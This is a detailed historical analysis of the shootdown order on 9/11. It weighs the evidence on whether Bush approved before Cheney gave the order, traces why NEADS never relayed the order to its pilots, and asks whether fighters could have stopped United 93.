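Rumsfeld returned to his office and spoke to Bush shortly after 10:00, apparently for the first time that morning. Nobody could remember what they said, but the 9/11 Commission found that the call was brief and that they did not discuss shootdown authority. Bush and Rumsfeld were the two people who could give the order, yet within about ten minutes Vice President Dick Cheney would have to say whether to shoot down an airliner. Rumsfeld then joined the White House video conference from another room and reached the NMCC shortly before 10:30. Cheney told him about the shootdown order at 10:39, about 25 minutes or more after first giving it, and Rumsfeld asked, "Who did you give that direction to?"

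Bush told the Commission that he had tried and failed to reach Rumsfeld, and that the shelter under the White House became his main contact. Rumsfeld's absence removed one of the two people who could authorize a shootdown and meant that Bush dealt with the military mostly through Cheney.

### From the tunnel to the order

Secret Service agents pulled Cheney out of his West Wing office just before 9:36, after Reagan National Airport warned about American 77. He entered the tunnel to the shelter at 9:37 and stopped partway, where there was a secure phone and a television. He asked to speak to the president, and while he waited he saw on the television that smoke was coming from the Pentagon. According to notes by people nearby, the two men were on the phone at about 9:45 and again, or still, at 9:55. Cheney urged Bush not to return to Washington. Cheney's wife, Lynne, joined him in the tunnel,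 and they reached the shelter's conference room at about 9:58. Bush's plane had taken off four minutes earlier.

Cheney said he learned on arrival that the Air Force was trying to put fighters over Washington, and that he called Bush to discuss their rules of engagement, the instructions on when pilots may use force. He said he saw no point in a patrol whose pilots did not know whether they could shoot at a plane that refused to turn away, and that Bush agreed. Bush also remembered such a conversation and said he had authorized the shootdown of hijacked aircraft.

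From 10:02 the Secret Service was reporting a plane heading for Washington. The plane was United 93, which crashed at 10:03, but the Secret Service kept reporting its projected positions. Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that it was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney said yes "in about the time it takes a batter to decide to swing," according to his chief of staff, Scooter Libby. Anthony Barnes, a Navy commander on duty in the shelter, told Graff that he had asked the question, and that he repeated it to avoid any mistake. A few minutes later the plane was reported to be 60 miles away, and Cheney again said yes.

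Joshua Bolten, the White House deputy chief of staff, was at the table. After what he called "a quiet moment," he suggested that Cheney contact Bush and confirm the order. Cheney called at 10:18, and Bush confirmed it in a two-minute conversation. At 10:20, aboard Air Force One, Bush told his press secretary, Ari Fleischer, that he had authorized a shootdown if necessary.

The evidence for these steps varies a good deal:

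| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About 9:45 | Bush and Cheney talk about the Pentagon attack | Fleischer's notes |
| 9:55 | Cheney is on the phone with Bush from the tunnel | Lynne Cheney's notes |
| About 9:58 | Cheney reaches the conference room | Shelter log |
| Shortly after 10:00 | Bush and Rumsfeld speak | Fleischer's notes |
| Between 9:58 and the first order | Bush approves a shootdown, by his and Cheney's account | Memories only |
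| 10:10–10:15 | Cheney authorizes an attack on a plane 80 miles out | Notes by Libby and Lynne Cheney |
| 10:12–10:18 | Cheney repeats it at 60 miles | Notes by Libby and Lynne Cheney |
| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order | Switchboard log, president's diary, Libby's notes |
| 10:20 | Bush tells Fleischer he has authorized a shootdown | Fleischer's notes |

According to the NMCC's chronology, quoted in the staff memorandum, the shelter relayed Cheney's order at 10:12. If that time is right, Cheney first gave the order close to 10:10.

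### The call that nobody logged

The whole dispute over Cheney's authority turns on whether Bush approved a shootdown before 10:10 or only at 10:18.

Besides the two men themselves, the best witness is Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, who sat next to Cheney. She remembered hearing him tell the president that the fighters were up and the pilots would want to know what to do, and then say, "Yes sir." She put this a few minutes, perhaps five, after they entered the room, so at about 10:03. Cheney's military aide also believed that Cheney had spoken to Bush soon after arriving, but had not heard what they said. Graff doubts Rice's timing because most of the air patrols were not in place until later. But the Langley fighters had reached Washington just before 10:00, and at 10:03 people on the White House video conference heard that there was a patrol over the city. Her memory fits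 those times well but would not fit the 10:18 call, because Cheney had already decided by then what the pilots should do.

However, the 9/11 Commission found no record of the call in the White House switchboard's phone logs, the Secret Service and Situation Room logs, four White House Military Office logs, a tape of the Pentagon's conference call, or the notes of Lynne Cheney, Fleischer, and Libby, who was sitting beside Dick Cheney. On the plane, Fleischer noted Bush's conversations with Cheney at 9:45 and with Rumsfeld shortly after 10:00, but he wrote nothing about shooting down airliners until 10:20.

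These gaps are suggestive, but the 9/11 Commission called its sources incomplete. The line between Air Force One and the White House shelter kept cutting off. For Bush's call with Rumsfeld, the Commission cites only Fleischer's notes and no phone log, so other calls that took place may also be missing from the logs.

At 10:03 Richard Clarke told the White House video conference that officials were asking the president for authority to shoot down aircraft. The conference received confirmation at 10:25. If Bush had approved before 10:00, as Cheney later claimed, Clarke had not heard about it. Clarke's report fits equally well with a call at 10:03 or soon after, or with a first approval at 10:18.

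### What Bush and Cheney told the Commission

Bush and Cheney met the commissioners in the Oval Office on April 29, 2004. They insisted on appearing together, did not take an oath, and allowed no recording. Wise (2004) reported in Vanity Fair that they had also prepared together. The agreement between their accounts is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if they had been interviewed separately.

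In November 2022, a declassification panel released a 31-page summary of the meeting written by Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director. The Intercept reported at the time that it was the only known official record. Three commissioners reviewed the summary, but a fourth, John Lehman, told Swann that it left out questions he had asked about Saudi Arabia. A remark's omission from the summary is therefore poor evidence that nobody made it.

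In *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (Zelikow, 2004), Cheney said that in their third call of the morning, before 10:00, Bush authorized shooting down airliners. The first call was from Cheney's office, the second from the tunnel and the third from the shelter. Cheney thought he had reached the shelter between 9:40 and 9:45, and later mentioned two logs that placed him there at 9:44.

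Those times conflict with another part of Cheney's account. He said his wife joined him in the tunnel before they walked to the shelter, but the Secret Service logged her arrival at the White House at 9:52, so he could hardly have been in the conference room eight minutes earlier. The later time for his own arrival does not rule out the call, but it leaves only about two minutes for it if Bush approved before 10:00.

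Commissioner Jamie Gorelick pressed Bush and Cheney on the sequence. She told Cheney that his times differed from the staff's and that he seemed to have a minute-by-minute timeline the Commission had not seen. The White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, offered to provide it. Bush cut in, "Look, he didn't give orders without my permission." When Gorelick asked whether they had discussed a shootdown before the first order, Bush thought they had, but was not sure whether he had been on the plane, on the tarmac or on the stairs.

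If Bush was on the tarmac or the stairs, they spoke before his plane took off at 9:54, while Cheney was still in the tunnel. Cheney said they spoke only generally in the tunnel and didn't discuss shooting down planes until he was in the shelter. They agreed that Bush had approved first, but Bush was unsure when, and two of his three possibilities contradict Cheney. Honest people could easily differ about such a morning, but the disagreement makes their account less reliable for the exact order of events.

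Bush may also have merged two calls in his memory. He told the commissioners that discussing the order had reminded him of his training as an interceptor pilot in the Texas Air National Guard. Andrew Card, his chief of staff, told Graff that he sat across from Bush on the plane, heard him authorize the shootdown, and then heard him say after hanging up that as a Guard pilot he could have been given such an order. Card did not give a time, so he could have been describing the 10:18 call.

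### Did Bush approve first?

Several commissioners did not believe the official account. "We don't see that it happened the way he recalled it," Bob Kerrey told Wise of Cheney's account. Another commissioner said anonymously that the members had deliberately avoided a conclusion because they did not want to say that the president and vice president were lying to them. Lee Hamilton, the vice chairman, told reporters in June 2004 that the only evidence for prior approval was Bush's and Cheney's statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*.

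After the White House saw a draft of the staff's findings, Gonzales wrote an angry letter, and Cheney phoned Hamilton and the chairman, Thomas Kean, to complain about the wording. Zelikow confirmed to Wise that the Commission then made changes to both the staff statement and the final report. He said its basic judgment remained that the account could be true, but that the Commission had found no documents to prove it.

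John Farmer, the Commission's senior counsel, told Swann in 2022 that none of the notes from that morning reflected Bush's recollection that he gave the order. That is accurate about the earlier call but too broad overall, since Fleischer's note at 10:20 records Bush saying he did. Swann and Graff both conclude that Cheney probably gave the order on his own.

Critics have also emphasized Bolten's suggestion to call Bush. Libby's note reads "Get President and confirm engage order," but Bolten told the Commission that he only wanted Bush to know that Cheney had carried out the order, and that he had not heard any earlier discussion of the subject with Bush. Wise interprets the suggestion as a polite warning to Cheney that he might have exceeded his authority.

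Bolten's oral history makes that reading less certain. In a 2016 interview, which the University of Virginia's Miller Center posted in July 2026, he said he had presumed that Bush and Cheney had already talked, because what to do about further hijacked planes "was the clear issue." In the Miller Center's excerpt, *He Very Calmly Issued the Order*, he also recalled the aide asking twice for confirmation, perhaps because Cheney was so calm that the aide thought he had misunderstood the question. Bolten was speaking fifteen years after the attacks, and he remembered the plane as 500 miles away at one point, a distance that does not appear in the Commission's account. His presumption suggests that when he told Cheney to confirm the order, he did not think the vice president was acting alone, but it is not evidence that the call took place.

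Cheney and Bush probably did speak between 10:00 and 10:10. Rice's memory is specific, and it matches the timing of the fighters' arrival. But she heard only Cheney's side, and what Bush said can't be inferred from Cheney's "Yes sir." The only evidence that Bush authorized a shootdown in that call is his word and Cheney's. Graff thinks most of the evidence points to Cheney acting alone, but that view gives a lot of weight to missing entries in logs and notes that people kept in a crisis.

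New documents may not settle this question. Swann wrote in 2022 that the notes of Libby, Lynne Cheney and Fleischer were still classified, but Fleischer released his in 2016, according to the Miller Center's *You're authorized to go to DEFCON 3*. The Commission had already read all three sets. The National Archives (2026) has proposed opening transcripts of interviews that Bush and his officials gave to news outlets about the attacks, but these are also later recollections.

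### Mineta's earlier order

Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta's account would place the sequence about 45 minutes earlier. He testified to the Commission in May 2003 that he reached the shelter at about 9:20 and found Cheney there. A few minutes later, he said, a young man came in several times to report that a plane was 50, then 30, then 10 miles away, and asked whether the orders still stood. Cheney replied that they did. Mineta took the plane to be American 77 and placed the exchange at about 9:25 or 9:26. If he was right, Cheney had given some kind of order before the Pentagon attack and before any call from the shelter in which Bush could have approved it.

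The Commission's timeline has Cheney entering the tunnel at 9:37 and the conference room at about 9:58. The Commission could not check the tunnel time against the Secret Service alarm data it came from, because the data was no longer retrievable. But other evidence supports the timeline. Cheney remembered seeing the burning Pentagon on television while he was in the tunnel. An agent who arrived in the conference room with him and Rice called his headquarters immediately, and a log records the call at 10:00.

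Cheney also told the commissioners that Mineta arrived at about the same time he did, and that Mineta had already instructed the FAA to ground planes. The FAA's order for every plane to land came after 9:42, so Cheney's account is hard to reconcile with Mineta arriving at 9:20.

The strongest objection to Mineta's timing is that the FAA did not find American 77 until 9:32, so nobody could have been counting down its distance from Washington at 9:25. Others in the shelter remember a very similar exchange after 10:10, when a plane was reported 80 and then 60 miles away and an aide asked the same question each time. Mineta most likely heard that exchange, or part of it, and placed it too early.

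One document, a log kept by NORAD's command director, seems to support him. According to an untimed entry, the vice president had directed that any threatening aircraft over Washington could be engaged. The staff memorandum lists the entry between events at 9:25 and 9:33 and calls it "an anomaly" in a note. The entry would make little sense at that hour, because Cheney was still in his office and no fighters were over the city. The NMCC's chronology has nothing similar until 10:12. Someone may have added the entry later, wherever there was space, but the memorandum does not explain the anomaly.

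### Was Cheney's order lawful?

If Bush approved first, Cheney was passing on the president's decision and needed no authority of his own. The order still bypassed Rumsfeld, which was irregular. Cheney told the commissioners that it was better for a president to deal directly with the secretary of defense. But it would be strange if a president who could not find the secretary of defense could not send the order through anyone else.

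Wise argues that Cheney acted unlawfully if Bush had not approved. The Constitution lets a vice president preside over the Senate, break tied votes, and take over if the president dies, resigns, is removed or cannot serve. Bush was away from Washington but able to serve. Bolten seems to have understood the arrangement the same way. In an interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol (2017), he described Cheney as sitting in for the president at the White House while Bush kept the authority to make decisions.

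The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the National Command Authority as the president and the secretary of defense "or their duly deputized alternates or successors." According to Zelikow's summary, Cheney said that Bush had told him in the tunnel call to do what he needed to do. Cheney's defenders could argue that this remark delegated the shootdown decision to him, but such a general remark would be a very weak basis for the power to destroy an airliner. Cheney relied instead on the later call about rules of engagement.

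A better defense is that Cheney had no time to ask Bush. He later said that after the attacks in New York and at the Pentagon "it wasn't a close call," and Swann allows that many people might forgive him for acting first in those circumstances. But this defense is weaker for the first order than it seems, because a plane 80 miles away flying at 500 miles an hour needs nearly ten minutes to arrive, and the call to Bush at 10:18 took two minutes. Still, Cheney had waited several minutes for a connection in the tunnel and could not count on getting through.

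Bush's confirmation at 10:18 removed the doubt about authority for any later shootdown. No pilot had fired on Cheney's word at 10:14, so lawyers never had to decide whether the president could approve a shootdown afterwards.

### The authority NORAD may already have had

General Eberhart may not have needed an order from Washington. When the Commission's staff looked for the source of the president's authority, they found rules that seemed to give some of it to military commanders. The 9/11 Commission memorandum draws on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's standing rules of engagement from January 2000 and the rules in NORAD's plan, which NORAD had amended in September 1999.

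The standing rules let the most senior regional commanders declare a force hostile within their areas, and they counted the NORAD commander among them. A hostile force could be civilian or terrorist, as long as it had committed a hostile act or shown that it intended to. NORAD's plan then set out three levels of rules tied to the defense condition, or DEFCON, a scale of military alert that runs from 5 in normal times to 1 for war:

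- Peacetime rules applied at DEFCON 5 and 4. Even then, the NORAD commander could declare a force hostile and order an attack on it.
- Transitional rules applied from DEFCON 3 upward. They gave certain commanders emergency authority to order attacks if they judged that an actual attack on the United States or Canada was under way.
- Wartime rules were available at DEFCON 1. They also took effect at any alert level if the NORAD commander declared an air defense emergency, or, for a single region or sector, if its own commander declared the highest air defense warning.

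Read literally, this might have let General Arnold in Florida, or even Colonel Marr at NEADS, put wartime rules into effect in his own area. The staff concluded only that shootdown authority "may have existed" below the president and the secretary, depending on how a commander interpreted the situation.

The government has blacked out several passages of the memorandum, including some about who could order an attack. The staff thought NORAD's rules were written for an attack from offshore, although nothing in them seemed to exclude one from inside the country. Under the standing rules, peacetime military operations within the United States came under separate rules, decided case by case. The hijacking instruction of June 2001 also banned gunfire against suspected hijackers. To order a shootdown under the standing rules, a commander would have had to decide that he was facing a military attack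 and that the hijacking rules no longer applied, which would have been reasonable after the second crash.

When Commissioner Slade Gorton asked whether the Defense Department had lacked any authority before the attacks to shoot down hijacked planes, Bush answered, "Absolutely," and Cheney said that was his understanding too. That answer looks too simple given the memorandum, but NORAD's commanders acted as though it were true. At 9:40 NORAD told the NMCC that Eberhart was not declaring an air defense event and wanted to wait for more information. At 10:26 the continental region was still telling its western sector that peacetime rules applied and that the national leadership was working on changes.

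That reluctance is understandable, because NORAD had conflicting reports about which planes were hijacked, and its people had not practiced shooting down a domestic airliner on their own commander's judgment. A commander could learn that he had this authority only by comparing two rulebooks, so it was of little use during an attack.

At 10:41 Rumsfeld told Cheney that he was recommending DEFCON 3. Cheney agreed but said Rumsfeld should take it to Bush for a decision. General Myers declared DEFCON 3 at 10:46, which was 43 minutes after United 93 crashed. This put the transitional rules into effect, and in the staff's view Eberhart then had clear authority to order a shootdown.

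Cheney's answer about the alert level shows that he knew which decisions belonged to the president, yet he had not sent the aide's question about the airliner to Bush. He may have believed he already had Bush's permission to shoot, or thought that an approaching plane, unlike the alert level, could not wait.

### Did it make any difference?

The question of whether Bush approved the shootdown order before Cheney gave it concerns about eight minutes, from Cheney's first order at around 10:10 to his call with Bush at 10:18. No hijacked planes were in the air during that time, because United 93 had crashed at 10:03. No pilot fired or came close to firing on the order. NEADS did not see it until 10:31, thirteen minutes after Bush had confirmed it, and never passed it to its pilots. Graff calls the question of Cheney's authority "somewhat academic" for this reason.

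The unlogged call matters more for judging what Bush and Cheney said later. Farmer has written that the administration's version implied a working chain of command, with the right officials making the critical decisions. That impression is wrong even if the account of the call is true, because Rumsfeld took no part in the shootdown decision, and neither he nor Bush raised it when they spoke.

A shootdown order with clear authority could also have done harm. At about 10:30 the shelter received reports of another hijacked plane 5 to 10 miles away, which was actually a medical evacuation helicopter. Cheney told the military to shoot it down, and this time Bush had clearly approved such orders.

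## Why the shootdown order never reached NORAD's pilots

Cheney's order reached the Pentagon quickly. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff memorandum, an officer in the White House shelter passed it on at 10:12. Between 10:14 and 10:19, a lieutenant colonel at the White House repeated it several times on the air threat conference call. The next known relay was at 10:31, when General Arnold in Florida had his staff send the order to his sectors over NORAD's chat system. The 9/11 Commission never worked out how the order got from the Pentagon's call to Arnold.

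During part of that time, Arnold's staff was telling people that the peacetime rules of engagement still applied. The sector that defended the western states asked about the rules at 10:11 and got that answer from the region at 10:16. The region had just cleared its sectors to load radar-guided missiles that could hit a plane beyond the pilot's sight, so at 10:24 the western sector asked again for help with the rules. Its director of operations did not know when his pilots could use the missiles.

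General Eberhart was traveling to NORAD's operations center inside Cheyenne Mountain during some of this. He had hesitated to leave his office after the second crash because he expected dead spots in the car's communications, and he left at about 9:30, by NORAD's best estimate. In an interview recorded in the 9/11 Commission's *Kevin's NORAD HQ notes* (2004), he remembered hearing about Cheney's order just before he got inside and asking for something more specific. He wanted to see "a hostile act, hostile intent" before anyone fired, and he recalled sending that guidance to everyone in the system. Arnold's message did not include this condition, and the log entries in the staff memorandum don't show Eberhart's guidance going out separately.

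The conditions for firing changed almost every time someone passed the order on:

| Time | Sender and recipient | When a pilot could fire |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | White House shelter to NMCC | If the fighters confirmed a hijacking |
| 10:16 | White House shelter to NMCC | If a plane was flying toward Washington without authorization |
| 10:31 | Arnold to his sectors | If a "track of interest" did not respond |
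| 10:42 | Arnold's region to its sectors | To save lives on the ground, if a plane did not respond |

A fighter pilot alongside an airliner would have had trouble meeting the first condition, because he could not easily tell who was flying the plane. The 10:31 version was much easier to meet, because an airliner with a failed radio could have qualified. Controllers had assumed for much of the morning that silent planes had radio failures.

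### "Negative clearance to shoot"

People at NEADS had been asking about this for an hour. At 9:33, just after the Langley fighters took off, someone in the weapons section asked whether they would shoot the plane down if it had passengers on board. Kara, who describes the recording in *9-11*, hears no answer. At 9:46 an officer at a Midwestern base, whose fighters NEADS wanted for Delta 1989, asked what authority the request came from. The sergeant on the phone could say only that it came from Colonel Marr. Half an hour later the commander at Syracuse asked to speak to Marr personally, because his jets had loaded guns and might have to shoot down American airliners. He was put through to another officer and was told that someone would call back.

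NEADS had considered how a shootdown would work. At around 9:20, someone on the operations floor used the phrase "heaters in the face." Major Fox, who ran the weapons section, told the 9/11 Commission that this meant flying at an airliner head-on and firing heat-seeking missiles. He thought Major Nasypany had been planning ahead.

Shortly after 10:07, one of the controllers had an unknown aircraft over the White House and asked what the Langley pilots should do about it. "Intercept and what else?" he said. He was told "negative clearance to shoot." The 9/11 Commission attributes that instruction to Nasypany and places it shortly after 10:10, at about the time Cheney first authorized a shootdown. The pilots were to "ID type and tail," which meant flying close enough to identify the kind of aircraft and read its tail markings.

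By 10:13 NEADS had identified the unknown aircraft as one of its own Langley fighters. If the shootdown order had arrived ten minutes after Cheney gave it instead of twenty, it would have reached officers who had just sent armed pilots to intercept a fellow pilot.

### Three officers and a chat message

When the order appeared at 10:31, the staff on the NEADS floor read it aloud. On a recording that staff of the 9/11 Commission (2004) played at a public hearing, one of the floor's leaders told the controllers that they could now shoot down aircraft that did not respond. The controllers acknowledged this, but one of them then reported that the director of operations was "saying no." The leader seemed surprised and repeated the message, stressing that it came from the vice president.

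The order had to go from Marr to Nasypany to Fox, and then to the controllers who talked to the pilots by radio. Marr told the Commission that he did not pass it on because he was unaware of its ramifications. Nasypany and Fox said they were unsure how the pilots would, or should, proceed with the order.

The message left out most of what a pilot would have needed, so these explanations are less evasive than they can sound. Arnold's staff had not specified how many warnings to give, what counted as a response, or whether a pilot who found an unresponsive airliner should fire on his own judgment or call NEADS first. The pilots over Washington did not know that the threat came from hijacked airliners.

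Fox was also careful because he had learned in training that even intercepting a flight that began inside the United States needed approval from above NORAD, such as from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or the National Security Council. The clearance to destroy one reached him as a line of text attributed to the vice president, who was not in the chain of command. Arnold's region sent the clearance again at 10:38 and added the explanation about saving lives at 10:42. Neither message changed what the pilots were told. At 10:51 one of the Otis fighters over Boston asked for the current rules, and less than a minute later was told "at peace." Fox added that NEADS was keeping the clearance to shoot for itself.

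The one exception was Captain Brian Nagel, who was directing the fighters in the Midwest from another desk on the same floor and understood the guidance differently. At about 11:03 he told the leader of a pair of F-16s from Syracuse that there was "clearance to kill, if required," and then went back to Nasypany to check the details. About three minutes later he gave the pilot more specific rules, which the pilot acknowledged. Over Pittsburgh, the pilot could intercept any traffic, and he could engage a plane if it ignored hand signals and attempts to divert it and kept heading toward the city in a threatening way.

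A version of the order did reach pilots under NORAD's command, but only an hour after the last hijacked plane crashed. At about the same time, NEADS was learning that the military had gone to DEFCON 3, so Nagel may have been passing on new guidance instead of Arnold's message. His wording was also far better, and a pilot could have followed it, which is probably the clearest evidence that the 10:31 message was not good enough to send.

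### What Cheney told Rumsfeld

Leaders in Washington did not know that the order had stopped at NEADS. When Cheney told Rumsfeld about it on the conference call at 10:39, Rumsfeld asked whether it had reached the pilots. "Yes, it has," Cheney said. Rumsfeld asked whether planes over the city had those instructions at that moment. Cheney said they did and added, "it's my understanding they've already taken a couple of aircraft out."

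The fighter pilots had not fired at anything. At 10:18 the NMCC told the shelter that United 93 was reported down in Pennsylvania, and someone there asked on Cheney's behalf whether a fighter was responsible. Neither NORAD nor the FAA had any information about an engagement. Twenty minutes later, the question was still open, but Cheney spoke to Rumsfeld as if fighters had shot down two planes. Rumsfeld replied that he couldn't confirm it, that one plane was down, and that no pilot had reported shooting it down.

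Rumsfeld was right to ask whether the order had reached the pilots, but he asked Cheney, who knew only that it had left the shelter. Only NEADS or the pilots could have told him whether it had arrived. NORAD was on the same call, so Rumsfeld could have asked its representative, although he might well have gotten the same wrong answer. When the Commission's staff interviewed Eberhart in 2004, he still assumed that the order had reached the pilots, and he said it would have been "most important" for them to have it.

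Rumsfeld told the Commission that his main concern was for the pilots to have a clear understanding of their rules. If he had known that they had no permission to fire, he could have started by fixing that. But the two most senior officials on the call wrongly believed that the pilots defending Washington already had permission.

### The helicopter five miles out

Several minutes before that conversation, Cheney had ordered the attack on the medical evacuation helicopter, which people in the shelter mistook for a hijacked plane a few miles away. He thought he had only a minute or two. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, passed the order on to the conference call and added that any information the military could gather about the aircraft first would be useful.

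Kara's work on the radio tapes in *9-11* probably identifies the helicopter. At 10:23 controllers at Dulles told Reagan National about a medevac helicopter whose crew wanted to return from Hagerstown, Maryland, to their base at Fort Belvoir, south of Washington. The controller at Reagan National strongly advised against it, saying "he will be shot down." He had some reason to think so, because since 10:04 the tower at Andrews Air Force Base, just outside the city, had been warning on the radio that any aircraft entering Washington's airspace would be shot down, though no one had yet given a shootdown order. Kara is about 75 percent confident that the tower's instructions came from the Secret Service.

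At 10:33, controllers gave the helicopter permission to go home. In the same minute, according to the Commission's timeline, Hadley told the conference call that "we need to take them out."

Controllers at Reagan National had an open line to the Secret Service, and at 10:31 they had the leader of the Langley fighters on their frequency at the Secret Service's request. Over the next two minutes, the controller and the pilot established that the other fast-moving aircraft were his wingmen and refueling planes, and that there was no other traffic over Washington. So while people in the shelter were ordering a hijacked plane shot down, the controller and the pilot, who were best placed to see it, agreed that no such plane was there.

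### A second air force over Washington

The fighters at Andrews belonged to the 113th Wing of the District of Columbia Air National Guard. The wing had no air defense duty and was outside NORAD's chain of command. According to *The Air National Guard Responds on 9/11* (Wackerfuss, 2011), it also had no way to communicate with the rest of the country's air defenses.

General David Wherley, the wing's commander, contacted the Secret Service after hearing secondhand that it wanted fighters in the air. According to Kara, he wanted to hear the request from someone more senior than the person on the phone. He ended up speaking with an agent who was listening to a colleague at the White House on a second phone. The colleague said he was relaying instructions from the vice president. Wherley was to protect the White House and take out any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He translated this as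 "weapons free," a rule that leaves the decision to fire to the pilot, or here to the lead pilot.

This chain was far shorter than NORAD's and gave pilots permission they could act on, but it bypassed the secretary of defense, NORAD and the NMCC. Major Daniel Caine, who was supervising flying at Andrews that morning, pointed out to the 9/11 Commission that the Secret Service has no authority to launch military aircraft. Bush and Cheney said they had not known the Andrews fighters were airborne. The Commission found no evidence that NORAD headquarters or officers in the NMCC knew that morning either, and Eberhart said in 2004 that he had only recently learned of the fighters' involvement.

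The first Andrews jet took off at about 10:38. Its pilot, Major Billy Hutchison, had just come back from training in North Carolina, and he went up again with very little fuel, no weapons and no authority to shoot. He was sent to check an unknown aircraft coming down the river, quite possibly the helicopter. He flew over the burning Pentagon at 600 feet, told the controller he could find only helicopters, and landed after about seven minutes.

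Lieutenant Colonel Marc Sasseville and Heather Penney followed at 10:42 with only training ammunition in their guns. Caine and another pilot took off at 11:12 with missiles.

It is less certain when these pilots became weapons free. The Commission says that Wherley gave this instruction to everyone who launched from 10:42 onward, and Caine remembered all four pilots standing near the operations desk when he did. But Sasseville told the Commission that he took off without clear rules, received permission to intercept about twenty minutes into the flight, and heard "weapons free" only later in the day. Kara found a recording from 10:48 in which Sasseville told a controller that the next pair would be "at peace, as well." A recording is better evidence than memory, so the first pair may not have considered themselves weapons free at that point. There is less doubt about the pair with missiles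 because, according to Kara, they had signed that they had the authority.

Caine understood that the two groups of fighters over Washington had different rules. The Langley fighters were at about 25,000 feet, talking to NEADS, and the Andrews fighters were at 11,000 feet, talking to civilian controllers. Sasseville knew from a controller that there were F-16s above him but not whose they were, which he called a "potentially dangerous situation." He did not know what NEADS was. Caine did, because he had once served at Syracuse, but his phone call to NEADS lasted a minute at most and accomplished nothing. Caine worried less about one group shooting at the other than about a collision if both went after the same target.

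Civilian controllers at Reagan National did the most to keep the Langley and Andrews fighters apart. They told the Langley pilots at 10:40 that an F-16 had just left Andrews, and they told Sasseville at 10:44 about the fighters overhead. The pilots then agreed that one group would patrol high and the other low.

Sasseville thought it was fortunate that his unit was outside NORAD's chain of command, because it could respond faster. His unit did get permission to fire sooner, but it took longer to get armed fighters into the air. By Kara's count, fully armed jets took off from Andrews 97 minutes after the Secret Service first alerted the base at 9:35, whereas the Langley fighters were over Washington 51 minutes after NEADS put them at battle stations. For most of the time that the Secret Service was trying to get armed planes from Andrews, three F-16s from Langley were already circling the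 city, and controllers at Reagan National knew they were there.

### If the order had gone out

If Marr had relayed Arnold's message at 10:31, the order could only have endangered friendly aircraft, because there were no hijacked planes left to shoot down. Besides the medevac helicopter, there were military and police helicopters around the Pentagon, refueling planes, the Langley fighters themselves and soon the fighters from Andrews. Some of them might not have answered a Langley pilot's call, if only because they were on another frequency.

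Even so, a disaster was not very likely. The weather was clear, and a pilot close enough to read a tail number could hardly have mistaken a helicopter for an airliner. The leader of the Langley fighters told Kara that he would have used secret codes to check more than once that a shootdown order was genuine, though the Andrews pilots did not carry the codes. Caine said that nobody that day was going to shoot at something he had not identified by sight, weapons free or not. Eberhart guessed that the pilots would have been "trigger hesitant, not trigger happy." Hutchison's flight supports that guess, since he went looking for a supposed attacker, found helicopters, and went home.

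There is a serious argument against what the NEADS officers did. No one yet knew that the attack was over. The officers' superiors had decided that the pilots should be able to fire, and if a fifth airliner had come toward Washington at 10:35, the pilots would have needed to know they were allowed to before they found the plane. It is also uncomfortable that three officers set aside an order from above because they found it unclear.

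On balance, holding the order back was sound. The officers were the first in the chain who had to turn its wording into instructions for a pilot, and they could see that the wording was inadequate. They had also just seen how easily one of their own fighters could be mistaken for a suspect aircraft. Fox's later arrangement, in which a pilot would identify the plane and NEADS would decide, kept most of the protection against a mistake and added perhaps one radio call. The Otis pilot who asked at 10:51 was told about this arrangement. NEADS should have told the Langley pilots the same thing at 10:31, along with what they were looking for.

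The main failure was that no one seems to have reported the decision to withhold the order from the pilots. The Commission does not describe Marr or anyone else at NEADS telling Arnold about it. If Arnold had known, he could have supplied the missing conditions or insisted that the order be passed on, and Rumsfeld might have received an accurate answer when he asked about the order eight minutes later.

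## Whether United 93 would have been stopped, and why early official accounts were wrong

NORAD officials maintained that if the passengers of United 93 had not fought back, fighters would have shot the plane down before it reached Washington. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz had said on television four days after the attacks that the Defense Department had been following the plane and was prepared to shoot it down. That same day, General Paul Weaver, who commanded the Air National Guard, told reporters that nobody had notified his units to launch against United 93 and that they "weren't even close."

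Weaver was right about what happened. Whether fighters could have stopped the plane if it had kept flying is a harder question.

### Six to sixteen minutes

The 9/11 Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington no earlier than 10:13 and probably before 10:23. NEADS heard about the hijacking at 10:07, so it would have had between 6 and 16 minutes. In that time, someone would have had to find the plane, get permission to destroy it and pass the order to the Langley pilots, who were flying the only fighters over the city. The pilots would then have had to check that the order was genuine, reach the plane and fire.

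Six minutes is a very cautious estimate. United 93 crashed 125 miles from Washington and would have had to average about 750 miles an hour to get there by 10:13, which is too fast for an airliner. At 500 miles an hour it would have arrived at about 10:18, giving NEADS 11 minutes.

At 10:10 a plane on that schedule would have been nearly 70 miles out, and fighters flying toward it at 9 miles a minute would have met it in about four minutes. But the pilots did not know where United 93 was or what they were looking for. Nobody had told them why they had launched, and their leader had guessed at a cruise missile attack from the sea. When he saw the Pentagon burning, he thought the Russians had "snuck one by us."

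NEADS might have found United 93 fairly quickly if it had still been flying. Its search after 10:07 failed because the plane had already crashed. At the 9/11 Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004), General Eberhart said that the FAA had not known where United 93 was either. Commissioner Richard Ben-Veniste corrected him, saying the FAA had tracked it from the moment of the hijacking, except for a brief loss near Pittsburgh. Cleveland Center could therefore have kept reading out the plane's position. That might not have been enough, since Boston Center had done the same for American 11 and NEADS never found it.

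The biggest obstacle to stopping United 93 was permission to fire, which reached NEADS at 10:31, eight minutes after the plane's latest likely arrival time in Washington. The delay would probably have been similar if the plane had kept flying, because people in the White House shelter already believed a hijacked plane was approaching, and Cheney's order still took about 20 minutes to reach NEADS.

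NEADS learned at 10:15 that United 93 had crashed. If the plane had still been flying, officers there would have been pressing their superiors for a decision.

### The generals' reply

General Arnold told the Commission in June 2004 that NORAD was seeking the president's approval and fully expected to get it. He said that if approval had not come in time, he would have used emergency authority and given the order himself.

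He also defended Colonel Marr for not giving the pilots clearance to shoot. The fighters over Washington were not yet chasing any particular plane. Arnold explained that air defenders train to send a pilot to intercept first and to pass on permission to fire only when the pilot needs it. By this account, "negative clearance to shoot" at 10:10 was a normal way to start an intercept, and NEADS could have changed it with one radio call.

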